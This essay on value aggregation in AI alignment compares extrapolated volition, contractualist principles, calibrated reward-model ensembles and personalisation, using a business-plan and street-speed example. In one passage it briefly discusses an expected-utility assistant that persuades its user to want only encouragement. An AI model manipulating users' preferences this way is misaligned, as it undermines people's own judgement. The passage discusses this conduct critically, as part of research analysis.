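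Even a small extrapolation can be awkward. If the user with the weak business plan knew everything about it, she wouldn't need a verdict, so the AI has to ask what a better-informed version of her would want it to tell the actual user. That version might choose the blunt answer because she knows what is at stake, or the softened one because she knows how easily the user gives up.

### Does reflection lead everyone to the same place?

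Yudkowsky thinks different ways of defining what people would want if they knew more might lead to different answers, each best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as people would be glad to live with the result. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and lead his tribe with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical simulation could die out. Nobody would wonder about this without first learning about such simulations, so what the hunter-gatherer would want after learning more may depend on what he learned. One teacher might send him to a university and another to a monastery.

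Where people's values end up also depends on whether they reflect alone or together. Suppose Nora gives honesty 52% of the weight and kindness 48%, while Omar does the reverse. If each reflects alone and mostly finds arguments for the side they already favour, each round might double their distance from an even balance. After four rounds, Nora would give honesty 82% and Omar would give it 18%. If they instead reflect together and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other every round, four rounds would shrink the gap from 4 percentage points to a quarter of a point. Yudkowsky's definition includes growing up together, which favours the second process, but it would also leave out social influences that people judge not worth including, possibly including pressure to conform.

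So somebody has to define reflection, and at first that would be the programmers. Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He defends his choice by imagining members of al-Qaeda building a superintelligence and afraid of getting it wrong. He would advise them to consult wiser versions of themselves and to include everyone, and he thinks he should follow the same advice. This is a good argument against openly partisan designs, but two careful teams could both follow the advice and still define "knew more" differently.

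The most serious objection is that people's extrapolated wishes might agree on something terrible. If only 20% of people cared about fairness after extrapolation, the other 80% might vote to exclude them, which Yudkowsky calls a real possibility. He refuses to prevent this by writing in a list of rights, because that would impose his own values and he expects that at least three of any ten rights he chose would be wrong. He suggests instead that someone could look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the system off. But that person might reject a good future because it looked shocking, just as, he says, even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. People who believe that basic rights don't depend on what anybody wants would also still object to leaving those rights out.

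Yudkowsky doesn't discuss the technical side, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how anyone could put such an ideal into practice.

### Four claims about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target, after rejecting what they call the preferentist approach to alignment. They describe it as a cluster of four claims:

- People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
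- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

They object to the first claim because, as described earlier, people make systematic mistakes, can't always compare their options, and have reasons that a ranking leaves out.

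They argue against the second that expected-utility theory explains how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. An assistant that follows the theory can also gain by changing what people ask for, as the frank assistant did when it persuaded its user to want only encouragement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system preferences only between ways of handling the same series of requests. It would then have no reason to prefer users who want encouragement, though the researchers say it is unclear how to build this at scale.

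They argue that the third claim fails because a person's preferences change and depend on other people's. They accept that one score can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. They also think the claim misdescribes current training. Raters usually judge which answer is more helpful or follows instructions better, so their choices are evidence about a standard of good assistance, not about what the raters want for themselves. The 100 readers might rank the blunt answer differently if a developer asked which answer was the best assessment rather than which they would like to receive.

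For the fourth claim, they imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted stories. Most would say yes, but adding up these answers leaves out the copyright holders' claims. They also doubt that any system could compute what would best satisfy everyone's preferences, or that any developer would have an incentive to build one that tried. Such a system would also concentrate a great deal of power.

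A utilitarian could accept much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the standard that makes an act right from the procedure for choosing acts, so a utilitarian could say that following rules and roles is the best way to raise total welfare. The remaining dispute is whether it makes sense to put all outcomes on one scale, and whether people have claims that matter apart from total welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover many topics briefly and don't claim to give a decisive argument on any of them.

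### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel argues that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the true moral theory. Without such principles, some people would impose their views on others. He also warns that training methods may not be neutral between moral theories. Reinforcement learning teaches a system to maximise reward over time, which suits utilitarianism better than the view that individuals have rights that no total benefit can override. In a 2025 paper, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling described alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

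Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want these principles to fit a system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. They suggest such an assistant would admit when it isn't sure what someone wants, and help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best. It would let people's values develop without manipulating them. Because other people matter too, it might try to dissuade a user who wanted to hurt someone in anger, and would refuse to help if that didn't work.

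The normative assumption is that a standard is justified if the people it affects could accept it on fair terms. Readers who disagree about the business plan might well accept a shared standard, such as one that requires an assistant to state serious financial risks clearly and otherwise let the user choose the tone.

People may not agree on which norms an AI should follow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that people who can't agree can often run separate systems without harming each other. They also expect people to agree more easily on norms than on a scale for ranking every outcome. That seems right, though agreeing on a vague norm may only postpone the dispute. They accept that disagreement is most dangerous when a system seriously harms others. Separate systems don't help in those cases, and the hope is that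 people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

### Approximating an agreement

Real negotiation is too slow for most decisions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI should estimate what people would agree to and put in more effort when accuracy matters more. The method that takes the most effort is to have people actually bargain, for example in a citizens' assembly. It takes less effort for the AI to simulate the bargaining or ask what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule. Applying a rule or precedent from an earlier agreement takes the least effort.

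They suggest measuring the quality of an agreement by multiplying people's gains:

mutual benefit = (gain of person 1) × (gain of person 2) × … × (gain of person n)

Each person's gain is the difference between their utility under the agreement and their utility without one. Suppose a town must choose one speed for self-driving cars on a shared street, and treat its drivers and pedestrians as two parties:

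| Speed | Drivers' utility | Pedestrians' utility | Product if both get 0 without agreement | Product if drivers get 5 and pedestrians 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2 | 9 | 18 | Drivers refuse |
| 40 km/h | 6 | 6 | **36** | 6 |
| 50 km/h | 9 | 2 | 18 | **8** |

Unlike a weighted sum of utilities, the product doesn't require anyone to compare a unit of a driver's utility with a unit of a pedestrian's. Doubling all the drivers' numbers, including what they get without an agreement, doubles every product, so the same option wins. But the result depends on what each side would get without an agreement, as the last column shows. If drivers can already go fairly fast, the product favours 50 km/h, which may seem unfair to pedestrians who never accepted the present arrangement. Someone must therefore decide what starting position would be fair.

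An AI following this approach would choose the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting the effort the method takes. Suppose applying an old rule of 50 km/h takes no effort and yields 18, while simulating a negotiation yields 36 but takes effort counted as 20. The AI should use the rule, since 36 − 20 is only 16. But if we double the drivers' units, the rule yields 36 and the simulation yields 72 − 20 = 52, so the AI should simulate. Subtracting effort makes the choice of units matter again. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

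People may also deny that a simulated agreement binds them. Predicting that Omar would accept a rule doesn't mean he has accepted it, and the simulation may have missed a reason he had to refuse. Levine and colleagues say that actual bargaining is most important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. This is sensible, but whoever runs the system still decides which situations those are.

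### Several sets of values at once

Another option is to preserve people's disagreement. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of reward models and give each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers, the weighted share of reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. In the running example, one model that ranks A over B over C, with a weight of 0.51, and another that ranks B over C over A, with a weight of 0.49, reproduce all three splits. Developers can then use each reward model to train a separate language model.

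The method requires only a count of how many people chose each answer, not who they were or which groups they belong to, so it can't recover each person's ranking. For example, every pair of answers could split evenly because half the people rank A over B over C and the other half rank them in reverse, so B is nobody's favourite. The same even splits could arise if half rank B over A over C and the other half the reverse, so B is the favourite of half of them.

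Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble can be fairly accurate. In a simple version of the argument, you pick k people at random and weight their reward functions equally. For any two answers, the average squared error is at most 1/(4k), so with 25 people it is at most 0.01, which means a typical gap of up to 10 percentage points. Some group of 25 must do at least as well as the average group. But Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for a single request when the exact splits are known. A developer also doesn't know anyone's full reward function.

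In practice they build the ensemble one model at a time. They train the first model on the shares of people who chose each answer, instead of only on the majority's choice. They train the second on the remaining error, readjust the weights, and repeat. If the first model in the running example ranked A over B over C, it would put support for A over B at 100% instead of 51%, and a second model that ranked B over C over A would correct this.

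They trained ensembles of eight reward models, all based on Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Average judgements per pair | Average share choosing the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

People made the judgements in every dataset except PersonalLLM, which uses scores from models. On requests not used in training, ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower calibration error than any single ranking could achieve, and the improvement levelled off at around six models.

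The single reward model is a weak baseline here because the comparison treats it as predicting 100% support for whichever answer it scores higher. In the running case, the best single ranking has an average squared error of about 0.16. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which predicts shares between 0 and 100%, has an error of about 0.03. The results therefore don't show that ensembles predict disagreement better than an ordinary reward model does. Halpern and colleagues reasonably use rankings because a language model's behaviour after training depends largely on which answers score higher. But they haven't trained separate language models to see how the ensemble works in practice. Instead, they had the reward models rank 100 answers to each of 50 requests, and found that models in the same ensemble ranked them differently.

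There are several ways to use an ensemble. Halpern and colleagues describe three, inspired by a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues:

- Balanced pluralism shows the user a range of answers or merges them into one. The version with separate answers takes its name, Overton, from the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism picks the language model that best matches a preference the user has stated.
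- Distributional pluralism picks a language model at random according to the weights, so that the answers as a whole reflect the population's split.

The third form is appropriate only if the split should be reproduced. That makes sense for stories or pictures, where variety is valuable. It makes less sense when 20% of raters chose a false answer because they missed the error, since a faithful ensemble would give false answers to one user in five. Halpern and colleagues accept that calibration may be wrong for sensitive or highly contested issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer, but these include many of the issues on which people most want their disagreement represented.

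They also prove that a developer can remove extreme reward models without losing too much accuracy. A model counts as extreme only if it disagrees with people at least twice as often as the best possible model does, plus a margin. This test can't exclude any model in MultiPref. Even a model that always matched the majority's preference would disagree with a randomly chosen rater about 37% of the time, so the threshold is at least 74%, but a model that always matched the minority's preference would disagree only 63% of the time. The test also measures how unpopular a model's preferences are, not how harmful they are, so it could remove a good minority view and keep a common prejudice.

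### Values fitted to each user

Personalisation goes further and gives each user their own reward function. One person supplies too few comparisons to train a separate model, so researchers start from a few reward components that all users share. They then use a handful of each user's choices to estimate how much weight that user gives each component, as Halpern and colleagues explain in their 2026 survey.

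The normative assumption is that people should have the final say over their own affairs. This is most convincing for questions of style. If a user wants bad news softened, for example, the preferences of 51 strangers seem a poor reason to refuse her. The assumption also removes the need to average her wishes with theirs.

But personalisation can trap people in their existing views. The survey warns that it may narrow the information they receive, which is one reason proponents of personalisation want to limit it. Halpern and colleagues gave a similar reason for using only a few reward models in their ensembles. An assistant that learned to encourage the user whenever she wanted encouragement might never mention the risk to her savings.

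Personalisation doesn't settle what the assistant owes other people. Suppose the user asks it to write a pitch that hides the plan's weak cash flow from an investor. Her comparisons show what she wants from a pitch, but the investor supplied none, so fitting the assistant to her more accurately won't protect him. If she also decides to invest her partner's savings, the partner's interests are missing too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore let an assistant promote its user's interests only as far as this doesn't harm or endanger others.

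A limit on harm to individuals still isn't enough, because small effects add up. Suppose 1,000 residents each set their car to drive faster. Each choice gives that resident 1 unit of utility and lowers every other resident's utility by 0.002 units, too little to notice. If all of them do it, each resident gains 1 unit and loses about 2, but a rule against causing anyone noticeable harm would allow every one of these choices.

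Yudkowsky considered giving each person an AI that followed their own extrapolated wishes, but decided against it as a starting point. Someone would first have to write the rules for how people's wishes interact, and if these rules were wrong, no individual's AI could change them. A collective procedure could later turn into a system of separate wishes, but not the other way around. He also pointed out that a baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that served only the baby's wishes might not help it grow up.

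### Two cases, four answers

The proposals differ most clearly when we apply them to both the business plan and the shared street:

| Proposal | The weak business plan | One speed for the street | What someone still has to combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated wishes | What a better-informed user would want the assistant to tell her | The speed on which better-informed wishes agree, if there is one | Everyone's extrapolated wishes, by strength and clarity |
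| Acceptable principles | Probably B, with the risks stated clearly | A speed that both sides could accept from a fair starting position | Views about what is fair and which objections are reasonable |
| Several sets of values | A and B side by side, or A for 51% of users and B for 49% | Two recommended speeds, with a vote or lottery to choose | The choices of whichever people the ensemble represents |
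| Personal values within limits | Whichever answer suits this user, perhaps even C | Each passenger's favourite speed, up to a shared limit | Views about the limit |

For the business plan, the last two proposals can give different users different answers, so nobody has to lose. But a user who is randomly given the blunt answer doesn't benefit from others getting the softened one. She might prefer to see both or choose for herself.

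The proposals agree more about C, which offers only encouragement. A better-informed user would probably not want the assistant to hide the risk to her savings, and a standard that most people accepted would probably rule out hiding it too. The ensemble doesn't choose C either, but only because neither group of readers ranks it first. Only the personalised assistant might choose C, if the limits allow it.

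On the street, one person's preferred speed affects everyone else, so personalisation can't settle what the shared limit should be. Sampling from an ensemble for each car would put cars on the road at different speeds, which could be worse for everybody than either speed alone. Sampling once for the whole town would choose one speed at random, and half the residents would not get the speed they wanted. The first two proposals are meant to produce a single answer, but they may not. If informed residents still disagree, an AI that waits for agreement leaves the cars at their current speed, which favours the residents who already prefer it.

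So each proposal still needs an aggregation rule somewhere, and choosing between the proposals is another collective decision, which can bring back the original dispute. If the 100 readers could choose only between majority rule, which picks A, and the Borda rule, which picks B, the 51 would have a reason to vote for majority rule and would win.

The readers would be more likely to agree if they had to choose one rule for many future questions. In the first set of ratings (Profile 1), the 51 only slightly prefer A to B, while the 49 strongly prefer B. Suppose each reader expects to be on the larger side 51% of the time and on the smaller side 49% of the time. A rule that always picks the majority's favourite gives each of them an average of 0.51, while one that picks the compromise gives them 0.949. All 100 would then have a reason to choose the compromise rule, even those who would lose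 slightly by it today. But this argument doesn't work for people who expect to be in the minority on almost every question, perhaps because of their religion or a disability, so they have more reason to ask for firm limits on what any majority or compromise can do to them.
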